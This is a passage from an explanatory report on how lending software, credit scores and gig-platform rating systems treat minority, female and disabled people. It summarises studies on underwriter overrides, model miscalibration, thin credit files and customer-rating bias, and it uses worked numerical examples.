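Under the new rule, the FHA's software could approve a borrower on its own, but people still reviewed anyone it did not accept. This matters for applicants with unusual files because the software could not give a final rejection. The FHA partly reversed the change in March 2019 and sent some more borrowers back to human review, with little effect on the number of loans.

### When an underwriter has the last word

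In most mortgage lending, a human can still overrule the software in either direction. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 to see whether lenders used this power fairly. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The researchers then took more and more of each application into account:

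| What they took into account | Black–white gap in rejections | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, loan size, income, place and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points between the mortgage denial rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and those of white applicants in the early 1990s. The gap has since narrowed. Bhutta and colleagues attribute this mainly to lenders' better compliance with fair lending law, so automation does not explain all of the decline.

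Some of the remaining gap may not be discrimination. The software isn't given applicants' race, but it was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded details. The records must omit something the software uses, such as savings. If Black applicants had less savings on average, a lender with strict savings rules would reject more of them without treating anyone differently by race. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants did have the largest unexplained gaps, and the least strict had almost none. This explanation is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the software showed almost no unexplained gap. Bhutta and colleagues conclude in the published version (2025) that such factors explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

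Among applicants with similar records, lenders were more likely to override the software to reject minority applicants and to approve white applicants. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires on average. In lending, the worry is that underwriters may give the benefit of the doubt unevenly, accepting one applicant's account of missed payments but not another's.

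Even so, removing the underwriters would have done little to narrow the overall gap in rejection rates. If every lender had followed the software, Black applicants' rejection rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher than white applicants', because their credit scores were over 40 points lower on average and their debts were higher. Bhutta and colleagues point out that discrimination elsewhere may have caused some of these differences, as when someone loses out on jobs and then falls behind on a debt. Software that treats identical files identically still carries the effects of any such discrimination into the loan decision.

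They found no clear sign that the unexplained gap was smaller at fintech lenders or larger in places with more racial hostility, although Howell and colleagues found both patterns in PPP loans. Differences between the two settings could explain the differing results. Mortgage lenders work under close supervision, and software scores nearly all their applications. In the PPP, small banks had to sort a large number of applications by hand, with little guidance on whom to serve first.

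### Interest rates

Lenders can discriminate in the rates they charge even when they approve applicants fairly. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same credit risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. On mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac turn into securities, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at traditional ones. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

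The current size of the gaps is open to dispute. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained interest rate differences of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019. These differences add $1 or $2 to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan. Borrowers can often pay more upfront for a lower rate, so comparing rates alone may be misleading.

A gap between groups at fintech lenders can't come from a loan officer's dislike of an applicant, but it could come from pricing by willingness to pay. Software that charges more to people who are unlikely to compare offers will charge a group more if its members shop around less, even if it doesn't know their race. Coots and colleagues note that American courts have rejected this kind of "market forces" defence for such gaps. A disabled person who finds it exhausting to phone five lenders could also pay more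 under such pricing, though no one seems to have measured whether this happens.

### How a model that ignores gender can overcharge women

Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that the online platform made in 2019, and looked first at profit instead of the risk score. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on every group, because riskier borrowers default more but also pay more. A higher return from one group suggests the lender overcharged it. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

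They used profit because default rates alone can mislead. A lender might accept anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most applicants in one group have a risk of about 2% and most in another about 8%, the second group will default far more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

The lender aims for a higher return from riskier borrowers, and men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so it should have earned more from them, not less. The gaps also didn't seem to come from some groups being better at shopping around, since they persisted when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had accepted the first offer.

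The best explanation is the miscalibration that the researchers found in their rebuilt version of the lender's risk model. Default rates on actual loans, which don't depend on the rebuilt model, support this explanation. Among borrowers paying the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

A model that doesn't use anyone's gender can make this error. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records, and 800 are men and 200 are women. For reasons the records don't show, 12% of the men and 8% of the women will default. That is 112 people, so the model gives everyone a risk of 11.2%, which is 3.2 percentage points too high for the women and 0.8 too low for the men. The calculation involves no prejudice and the average is exactly right, but the model assigns part of the men's risk to the women.

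The error is larger for the group that is rarer in the data. If only 20 of the 1,000 were women, the model would estimate 11.92%, almost exactly right for the men and nearly 4 points too high for the women. This hurts the rarer group if its members default less than other people with the same record, and helps if they default more. In the lender's data, women defaulted less and were overcharged, while Black borrowers defaulted more and got cheaper loans than their risk warranted. Coots and colleagues suggest that Black borrowers may default more because they have less access to family or friends who can help in an emergency, but stress that this is only one of many possible explanations.

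Other credit data show similar errors. Gies College of Business (2025) summarizes work by Liu and Liang, who found that credit scores disadvantage women in subprime borrowing. Coots and colleagues also cite research in which credit scores understated the risk of Black consumers and minority business owners.

These results seem to conflict with Bartlett and colleagues' finding that Black borrowers paid more than they should have. The studies cover different loans, and the audit covers one lender and tests only prices. A lender that rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass the audit.

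### Why lenders cannot make the obvious correction

If the model's errors arise because it lacks data on gender, the simplest remedy is to add it. Coots and colleagues trained a second model that used estimates of race and gender, and its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. The correction would help one disadvantaged group at the expense of another, raising approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowering them by 3 points for Black borrowers, whose average interest rate would also rise by 0.8 points.

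Overall accuracy hardly changed from the first model to the second. The usual measure is the chance that a model rates a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random one who repays. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored 0.665 and 0.667. An auditor who looked only at this measure would have seen little reason to prefer the second model.

US law forbids the second model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, using race or gender in a lending decision is "disparate treatment", even when the aim is accuracy. The ban made sense when a loan officer might ask a woman for a male co-signer, and it is still useful with software. Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications on which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. According to Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities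 in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones, although the researchers also found that the gaps can be eliminated. Hiding race prevents this direct penalty but not miscalibration.

Until recently, leaving the miscalibration alone was also legally risky. A policy that harms a protected group without a good business reason can count as "disparate impact", whatever the lender intended. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the ECOA, decided to stop using this test under the act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported. The ban on disparate treatment remains and covers neutral-looking data that a lender uses as a stand-in for race or gender, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes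 to Regulation B* (2026).

The rule took effect in July. A personal lender like the platform Coots and colleagues studied still may not correct its model by adding gender, and now has less legal reason to look for another remedy. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act (Winthrop & Weinstine, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

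Coots and colleagues mention another possible remedy, which is to find more data that predict default and explain the difference between the groups. No one knows which data would do this, or whether lenders could collect them.

### What is missing for disabled borrowers

No published study seems to compare how disabled borrowers fare under loan officers and under software. Such a study would be difficult because mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, ethnicity, gender and income to the government, but not disability. For other loans, the law prevents lenders from collecting even race and gender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's protected traits, as *Black Loans Matter* (2020) lists them, include receiving public assistance but not disability. Researchers might be able to identify some disabled borrowers by their income from disability benefits, but this would miss most disabled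 people who work.

The PPP result may apply only in part to people whose disability doesn't show on paper. A bank employee who never meets a business owner can guess race from a name and address, but not autism or a stammer, so automating the paperwork removes less bias against these applicants. Automation could matter more where they would otherwise have to talk to a loan officer.

Automation can also remove the help that loan officers give applicants. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, lenders often attributed the extra rejections of minority applicants to incomplete applications or details they could not verify. Other research they cite found that minority applicants were more likely to complete a mortgage application with a minority loan officer. A dyslexic borrower facing a long form may benefit more from a patient loan officer than from an unbiased program. Someone whose illness left them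 with a short credit history may gain little from either, because lenders' models predict less accurately for people with few records.

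## Why people with thin or unusual records are scored less accurately

Most lenders' software relies on a credit report, which lists a person's loans and credit cards and shows whether they paid on time. A credit score turns the report into one number. Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested whether that number predicts equally well for everyone in *How Costly is Noise?* They linked the anonymized credit reports of 50 million Americans to marketing and property records, and estimated who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses.

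No one can observe whether a person who was refused a mortgage would have repaid it, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the two years after applying. They then measured how often the score ranked a person who fell behind as riskier than one who didn't. By this measure, scores were 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A separate method, based on lenders' decisions, gave differences of 5% and 10%. The study did not cover disability.

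### Why tailored models barely helped

Credit scores may be less accurate for minority borrowers because the law bars credit models from using race, so a model can't account for a missed payment meaning something different in one group than in another. Another possible reason is that minority borrowers are too few to influence the model much. Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations by building their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 details about each. They trained a separate model for each group, then a single model that gave each group equal weight. Neither change noticeably narrowed the accuracy gap.

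This fits Coots and colleagues' finding that adding race and gender to a loan model hardly changed its overall accuracy. Women default less often than men with the same record, but that average difference does not help a model predict which women will default.

Differences in people's credit files explain more of the gap in accuracy. The chance that a score ranked two people correctly was 0.85 for applicants with 10 to 14 accounts and 0.72 for those with one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before and for those who had never had a mortgage. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that a single missed payment from years ago can disproportionately lower the score of someone with a thin file, although it may predict little about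 future repayment.

Thin files, past defaults and a narrow range of loans accounted for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps. Most of the rest came from people with no past defaults, whose first default was harder to predict if they were poor or from a minority. Adding records of payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often lack, did not help. In a revised version of the paper, Blattner and Nelson suggest that these borrowers' incomes are less stable, so their past payments predict their future ones less well.

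Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better models. Their machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score, and the gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers came from handling poor-quality data better. Both findings could be right, since a better model can help people with thin files and still predict better for people with full ones. But the studies seem to differ on how much models can improve, because Blattner and Nelson's own models performed only about as well as the commercial score.

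### How noise pulls people towards the average

A less accurate score need not be a lower one. To see who loses, suppose that people's true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that an evaluator receives a signal for each person, which is their quality plus noise, with no penalty. If the noise has variance v, signals have a variance of 1 + v, of which only 1 comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a person's quality is therefore

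estimate = signal / (1 + v)

If there is no noise, the evaluator should take the signal at face value. If v = 1, half the difference between a signal and the average is probably noise, so the evaluator should halve the signal. Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending uses a more general version of this formula, which combines several signals and allows each group its own average.

Suppose two applicants both have a signal of 1.5, and the employer hires anyone with an estimate of at least 1. If v is 0.25 for the first applicant, whose record is full, the estimate is 1.2 and the employer hires her. If v is 1 for the second, whose record is thin, the estimate is 0.75 and the employer rejects him. The employer is not prejudiced, and is right to expect less of the second applicant on the evidence available. But a strong applicant, with a true quality of 2, would get the job 93% of the time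 with the full record and 50% of the time with the thin one.

### When removing a penalty widens the gap

Now suppose an employer replaces its managers with a mechanical rule. The managers were equally unsure about everyone (v = 1) and took 0.3 off their estimates of atypical people. The rule applies no penalty. Its estimates are less noisy for typical people (v = 0.25) because it was built from data on many people like them, but they are as noisy as the managers' for atypical people (v = 1). The bar stays at 1.

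| Who decides | Typical people selected | Atypical people selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 7.9% | 3.3% | 4.6 points | 0.42 |
| Rule | 13.2% | 7.9% | 5.3 points | 0.60 |

These figures follow from the spread of the estimates, which have a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + v). When v is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, so the bar is 1.41 standard deviations above the average, and 7.9% of people on a bell curve are above that point.

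Atypical people's chances more than double, and the impact ratio rises. But the rule raises typical people's chances by more percentage points, so the gap between the groups widens. An employer could truthfully report that it had reduced the disparity or increased it, depending on which measure it chose. An impact ratio of 0.60 would draw scrutiny even though the rule doesn't penalize atypical people and the two groups are equally good.

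The example fixes the quality bar and lets the number of people selected vary. With 900 typical and 100 atypical applicants, the managers select 74 people and the rule selects 126. A lender might make the extra loans, but an employer with 74 vacancies would have to raise the bar to about 1.27. The rule would then select 7.8% of typical and 3.7% of atypical people, an impact ratio of 0.47. Atypical people would gain almost nothing from removing the penalty, because they would be competing with typical people whose quality the rule measures more accurately than the managers did.

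Noise can also help atypical people. With a cutoff of −1, which screens out only the weakest applicants, the rule selects 92.1% of atypical people and 86.8% of typical ones. A weak applicant with a thin record scores close to average, which is enough to pass. Thin records therefore do the most harm where few people are selected, as in Ameri and colleagues' experiment with accounting jobs.

Mortgage lending is less selective, but noisy scores still seem to matter. Lenders in Blattner and Nelson's data approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. The researchers estimate that if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. The gain for low-income applicants would be smaller. They found no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. A higher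 standard should have made barely approved minority borrowers safer than other barely approved borrowers, but 6.9% of the minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others.

All of this assumes the evaluator knows whose records are noisy. If the rule divided everyone's signal by 1.25, it would select 18.8% of atypical people and 13.2% of typical ones, because noise pushes some weak applicants above the cutoff. But an atypical person with an estimate of exactly 1 would have an expected quality of about 0.63. The employer would find that its atypical hires did worse than predicted, and might wrongly conclude it should be stricter with all of them.

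Something similar may be happening in credit. Blattner and Nelson found that a higher score predicted a smaller drop in default risk for minority and low-income applicants than for others, as one would expect if those applicants' scores were noisier. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) linked the credit records of over 25 million Americans to census and tax data. According to Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, this research showed that scores understate the risk of some groups but put members of those groups who repay perfectly at a disadvantage.

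A credit model can usually detect a thin file from the number of accounts it lists. A hiring model's input contains no similar sign if speech recognition has garbled the answers of an applicant who stammers.

### Disabled people's credit records

No published study seems to have measured how accurate credit scores are for disabled people. But their records more often have the features that Blattner and Nelson link to poor predictions.

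In 2023, the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, asked 29,483 households whether they had used any of the kinds of credit that usually appear on credit reports in the previous 12 months, as a rough measure of who has no credit score. Among working-age households, 31.4% of those with a disability had used none, compared with 11.9% of the others. Those with a disability were also more likely to have no bank account (11.2% versus 3.7%). Their rate was down from 18.3% in 2009, but ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that disabled adults were still more likely than others to lack an account in 2025.

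The CFPB (2025) estimates that in December 2020, 2.7% of all adults had no credit record and another 9.8% had one that was too sparse or too old to score. The same report cuts a widely cited estimate of 26 million adults without a record in 2010 to about half, because the original data left out many people's files. It gives no figures for disabled people.

Disabled people who have a credit record are more likely than other people to have a bad one. According to the National Disability Institute's *Access to Credit for Adults with Disabilities* (2018), 31% of disabled adults in a 2015 survey described their credit record as bad or very bad, compared with 13% of other adults. The gap appeared at every income level, so low income explains only part of it. Among households with at least $75,000 a year, the figures were 13% and 6%. These figures are based on respondents' own descriptions, not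 their credit scores.

The institute points out that most disabled people become disabled during their working lives, some after taking out loans they could afford at the time. Their income may fall just as their medical costs rise. Some conditions also come and go. *Credit Scores, Lending, and Psychosocial Disability*, by Guzelian, Stein and Akiskal, argues that people with mental illnesses can make disastrous financial decisions during an episode and be as capable as anyone else between episodes. Credit bureaus don't take this into account, and US law usually lets them keep negative information for seven years, so a few bad months can lower someone's score for years after they recover.

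Whether such a score is unfair depends on whether the missed payments are likely to continue. If the illness is likely to return and cause more of them, the low score is accurate, however hard that is on the borrower. If the person has recovered or now has help with money, the old missed payments are a poor guide to future ones. The credit report looks the same in both cases, so finding out which is more common would require comparing disabled borrowers' scores with their later payments.

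Someone with a five-year gap in their work record after an illness has fewer recent jobs and references, so the model pulls their estimate towards an average. If it groups them with everyone else who has a long gap, that average may be low.

### Unusual people with few similar cases

A thin record gives a model little information. An unusual record may contain plenty, but a model can still misread it if it has learned from few similar cases. In her talk *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, described testing models in 2015 that were meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She used the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, and all of the models would have run the friend over. After training on far more data about people in wheelchairs, they would still have run her over, and with greater confidence, because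 the extra data had strengthened the prediction that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

This is one person's account of early models, and it is weak evidence of how today's driverless cars would react. But it shows how more data about a category can make predictions worse for a member who differs from the rest. An employer that adds more autistic people to its training data could likewise make predictions worse for an autistic applicant who is unlike them.

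Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, pictures people's needs as a starburst. About 80% of the needs fall in the middle fifth of the space, and the rest are scattered far from the centre and from one another. Disabled people's needs are mostly at the edge, where predictions are least accurate. Treviranus therefore argues that a model's predictions will still favour the average even if its training data include disabled people in proportion to their numbers.

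Arithmetic supports much of this. A representative set of 100,000 loan records would include about ten people with a condition that affects one person in 10,000. If 10% of people with the condition default, an estimate of their default rate based on those ten cases would typically be wrong by about 9.5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases the typical error would be below 1 point, but finding them would take 10 million records. But Treviranus overstates the point, because a flexible model need not apply the average to everyone. It can learn that an unusual group is different if it has enough examples.

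*Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that disabled people may have more differences than similarities. Adding a field for disability to a lender's model therefore won't make its scores more accurate for many of them. A blind lawyer and a labourer with a back injury might get the same adjustment, and it could be wrong for both.

Treviranus's centre ran an early experiment, which it calls the "lawnmower of justice", that removed data from the middle of the distribution so that a model would give more weight to people far from it. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that such reweighting won't help people with thin records, because it adds no information about them. It might help people with full but unusual records, if the model had given them little weight because they were few.

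Some systems treat unusual people as suspect as well as scoring them badly. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) describes tools that flag unusual input as possible fraud, often because someone took an abnormal time to finish a task. A person who uses a screen reader or reads slowly because of dyslexia may need the extra time. They may then fail outright, however good their answers are, whereas a score pulled towards the average might still pass a low bar.

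### What more data can fix, and what it costs

More data helps most when the missing facts already exist. Many people without a credit card have paid rent on time for years, but credit bureaus historically received no record of it. They might, however, hear about an unpaid bill from a debt collector. By 2018 the bureaus had begun to accept on-time rent payments from landlords who chose to report them, according to the National Disability Institute, but the most common scores still ignored them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025), those most likely to benefit from such data include the 7 million adults with no credit record and the 25 million with thin files.

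Better information would not help everyone in these groups. It moves estimates away from the average in both directions, so it also reveals who pays late. In the worked example, making atypical people's records as informative as typical people's raises atypical people's selection rate from 7.9% to 13.2% when the bar is 1, but lowers it from 92.1% to 86.8% when the bar is −1.

Other gaps will remain no matter how much data a lender collects. No record shows whether someone's illness will return next year or whether their employer will close. Lenders also can't learn how people would repay loans that no one has given them, and each refusal keeps their files thin. Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with low scores and see who repays. The exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested in hiring follows the same logic.

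A lender can also learn more by asking the applicant. When Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders who knew only applicants' credit scores, wrongful rejections became more unequal between groups. The other information lenders had, which may include what applicants tell a loan officer, was therefore making up for some of the noise in the score. An automated lender that relied on the score alone would lose that benefit.

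The Pennsylvania Assistive Technology Foundation lends disabled people money for equipment such as wheelchairs, hearing aids and adapted vehicles. Its staff speak to each borrower an average of 14 times before making a loan. The National Disability Institute reports that the foundation had helped people borrow $35 million by 2018, with a default rate below 3%. This suggests that a lender who talks with applicants at length can find good borrowers whom a credit score would miss. The evidence is limited, though, because the foundation subsidizes interest and sometimes makes payments for borrowers who fall behind, and the institute does not report the borrowers' credit scores.

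Fourteen conversations also reveal a lot about a person, and disabled people have more to lose from this than most. The usual way to protect people in a dataset is to remove their names, but Treviranus points out that this fails for highly unusual people, because their other details can identify them. A file that records a rare condition, a job and a small town may describe only one person. People who ask for special treatment must also "barter" their privacy for it, as autistic candidates do when they disclose a diagnosis before an interview.

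Guzelian and colleagues argue that some businesses already use credit reports to target people with mental illnesses for harmful loans. Adding a note to the report that illness caused a borrower's missed payments might persuade a fair lender to overlook them, but it would also make the borrower easier for a predatory lender to find. A lender could instead ask applicants for the dates of a hospital stay, without the diagnosis, and keep the answer out of the shared report. Even then, the hospital's name might reveal the diagnosis.

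## How gig platforms turn customers' judgments into automatic decisions

Gig platforms, whose apps match drivers, couriers and tradespeople with customers, learn largely from whether customers were pleased, whereas credit models learn from whether borrowers repaid. About 43 million people in the European Union work through such apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and the companies use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them.

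Suppose the autistic analyst gives up on interviews and drives for a ride-hailing app. Each passenger rates him from one to five stars, and the platform automatically removes any driver whose average falls below 4.6. His job then depends on the discretion of hundreds of untrained passengers rather than a manager's.

As with a panel of evaluators, averaging reduces noise but not a reaction that many passengers share. Suppose a driver would average 4.68 stars on his driving alone, but one passenger in ten takes off a star because he doesn't chat. His expected average is then 4.58. If the platform counts his last 500 ratings, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, chance typically moves his average by only about 0.03. At any given time, he has about a three in four chance of being below the 4.6 cutoff, compared with about one in 200 if no one took off a star for his silence.

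Fortune (2020) reported on a lawsuit over Uber's rating cut-off of 4.6. Liu, a driver Uber had removed, said the rule automatically removed anyone who "looked different, dressed different, talked different, or acted different". According to Liu's complaint, Uber itself had cited racism in tipping as an argument against allowing tips in its app. Uber said it asks passengers to explain low ratings and does not count those based on problems such as traffic. That should remove some ratings based on things drivers can't control, but a passenger who dislikes a driver's voice or silence can easily give another reason.

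### From five stars to thumbs up

The best evidence on customer ratings concerns race and comes from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) summarize their *Nature* study in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. The data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79. HR Dive reported that non-white workers got top marks 83.4% of the time and white workers 86.9%.

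Customers rated non-white workers only about 1.5% lower than white workers, yet non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. The researchers attribute the larger earnings gap to the platform's pay rule, which used a worker's average rating to set pay on later jobs.

The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. Customers approved of 95.9% of white workers' jobs and 95.4% of non-white workers' jobs, and the income gap disappeared. Rice Business specifies that it disappeared entirely for new workers. Non-white workers who had joined earlier may have caught up more slowly if the platform still counted their old star ratings.

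Botelho and colleagues think that five-star ratings left room for subtle bias. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so four was a low rating, although a customer might mean it as praise. Someone with a mild, perhaps unconscious, bias could take off a star without feeling unfair. On a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale, the same customer would have to rate good work as bad.

The platform's records alone cannot show that the gap came from bias, because a two-point scale hides small differences of any kind and would also have closed the gap if white workers had been doing slightly better work. In the researchers' online experiments, however, participants rated identical work by white and non-white workers. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, but such beliefs affected ratings less when participants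 used thumbs up or down.

Changing the scale may not be necessary. In another experiment, participants kept the five stars, but the researchers told some of them to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those participants rated non-white workers more favourably, even if they held the same beliefs. DeCelles, one of the researchers, called this the most interesting discovery in an interview for the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. Maras and colleagues found something similar in job interviews, where a clearer question narrowed the gap between autistic and non-autistic candidates.

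The researchers studied only male workers on one platform and call for replication. Customer bias is not limited to that platform. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain that found evidence of customers discriminating against staff by race and gender. In *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*, Ravanera says that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might also help disabled workers, but that this needs research.

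The answer probably depends on how customers' dislike is spread. Suppose three workers do equally good work for 100 customers each, and that four stars would become a thumbs up and one star a thumbs down:

| How customers react | Ratings | Average stars | Thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is put off | 100 fives | 5.00 | 100% |
| Ten are slightly put off | 90 fives, 10 fours | 4.90 | 100% |
| Three are strongly put off | 97 fives, 3 ones | 4.88 | 97% |

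The two workers who lose stars have almost the same average. Switching to thumbs removes the whole penalty for the worker whom customers slightly dislike, but the other still gets three extra thumbs down in every hundred ratings, which would stand out on a platform where about 95% of ratings are positive. A quiet autistic driver may be more like the worker in the second row. A deaf courier whose customers get angry when she doesn't answer the phone may be more like the worker in the third row, and changing the scale would do little for her.

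Botelho and colleagues also suggest replacing the single overall rating with several specific questions, each with a good or bad answer. This might help both workers, because a passenger asked whether the driver arrived on time and drove safely has no obvious place to record that the driver was silent.

### Work without an interview

Sannon and Cosley interviewed 24 disabled gig workers for *Toward a More Inclusive Gig Economy* (2022) and found that the platforms gave them work without an interview. This removes the step at which managers kept rejecting the analyst. But the platforms then judged the workers continuously. The workers described pace targets, customer ratings, and being removed without explanation.

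The Future Skills Centre's *Disabled gig workers in Canada* (2024) found a similar pattern in interviews with 21 workers. Most had more bad experiences than good ones, and many had turned to gig work because they lacked other options. Yet most said they preferred it, usually because it was flexible, according to the Centre's *Project Insights Report* on the same interviews. These answers are consistent if ordinary jobs are worse. Someone with a fluctuating illness can stop gig work on a bad day without asking a manager for an accommodation, but gets no sick pay for that day. Most of those interviewed also thought the income too unpredictable to live on.

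Neither study can show how often platforms treat disabled workers badly, because the samples are small and the researchers did not compare disabled workers with others. There is a little evidence on whether customers avoid hiring disabled workers. *No matter what the name, we're all the same*, a study of discrimination in ride-sharing, cites work by Dai and Brady in which a platform worker's disability had no significant effect on hiring decisions. That is more encouraging than Ameri and colleagues' experiment with accounting jobs, but it is a single result and does not cover how customers rate workers after hiring them.

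Deaf drivers have had more attention from the platforms than most disabled workers. In 2015, Uber began notifying passengers when their driver was deaf or hard of hearing (Fortune, 2015). It also replaced phone calls to those drivers with text messages and prompted their passengers to enter a destination in the app. Uber also offers a light that flashes when a trip request comes in. Drivers who want these features must identify themselves as deaf in the app.

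Lee, Hubert-Wallander and colleagues' study *Understanding and Designing for Deaf or Hard of Hearing Drivers on Uber* (2019), which Uber published, drew on interviews, survey answers, support requests and tweets. It found that deaf drivers got by with a mix of Uber's features and their own workarounds, so the features had not solved every difficulty.

The notice automatically tells every passenger that the driver is deaf. This could protect the driver's rating, because a passenger who gets no reply to a question knows why. It could also lead some passengers to cancel before the car arrives. An autistic job applicant, by contrast, can decide at each interview whether to mention a diagnosis.

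### Rules that treat every worker the same

Other parts of the system don't depend on customers' opinions at all. They work separately from ratings and affect different people.

A ride-hailing app assigns a driver, and the passenger sees the driver's name and photograph only afterwards. On marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork, customers choose workers themselves. Search rankings and ratings there affect who gets offers, and many workers see their invitations dry up over months, according to Wang (2026) in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*.

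Hiding identity until the match should help anyone whom customers would skip if they chose from a list. *No matter what the name* cites a study by Simonovits and colleagues in which Arabic men seeking to share rides were much less successful than Russian, Dutch or Chinese travellers. But a passenger who would not have picked a driver can still cancel or leave a low rating, so some of the bias may move to a later stage. Hiding identity also prevents a worker with a stammer from warning a customer before they meet.

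A pay formula cannot offer someone less because he seems unsure of himself, as an employer in a salary negotiation might, but it can still produce pay gaps. Cook, Diamond and colleagues, in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber's pay formula did not use gender, yet men earned about 7% more per hour than women. The researchers traced the whole gap to differences in driving speed, experience with the app, and where drivers worked, with speed accounting for about half. They found no sign that discrimination by passengers contributed.

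The study did not cover disability, but a formula that rewards speed will lower some disabled people's pay by more than 7%. Suppose an app pays $6 for each delivery. A courier who completes three an hour earns $18, and one with arthritis who completes two earns $12. An employer who paid both by the hour would bear the cost of the slower work, and might refuse to hire the second courier for that reason. Under the formula, she gets work she might not otherwise get, but earns two thirds as much per hour as the faster courier.

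Platforms can also require workers to meet targets, such as a minimum speed or a share of offers they must accept. Targets protect customers from long waits and help fast workers, but they hurt a driver with a bad back who turns down airport trips because of the luggage, since an acceptance rate doesn't record why a driver declined a trip.

Platforms and workers disagree about how strict such targets are. Uber said in *Driver access to the platform* (2023) that it does not remove drivers for low acceptance rates or high cancellation rates. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* that Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York delivery workers, says companies use the threat of removal to make workers move faster and complete more orders. Both claims could be true, because Uber was describing drivers and the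 group represents couriers. A company could also ignore refusals but still punish lateness.

Identity checks protect customers from impostors, and workers from people who steal their accounts, by looking for anything out of the ordinary. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes Gregory Hardin, a Chicago-area driver who said he had high ratings. Uber flagged his account when he logged in from a new phone and removed him within two weeks. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes another driver who lost work after the company mistakenly marked her temporary licence as fraudulent. Uber said that AI did not make that mistake.

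Neither report mentions a disability. But checks like these treat abnormality as a sign of possible fraud, as do the tools that flag abnormally slow answers. A driver whose face has changed after surgery, or who needs someone else to help with the app, could be mistaken for an impostor despite having good ratings.

### What appeals change

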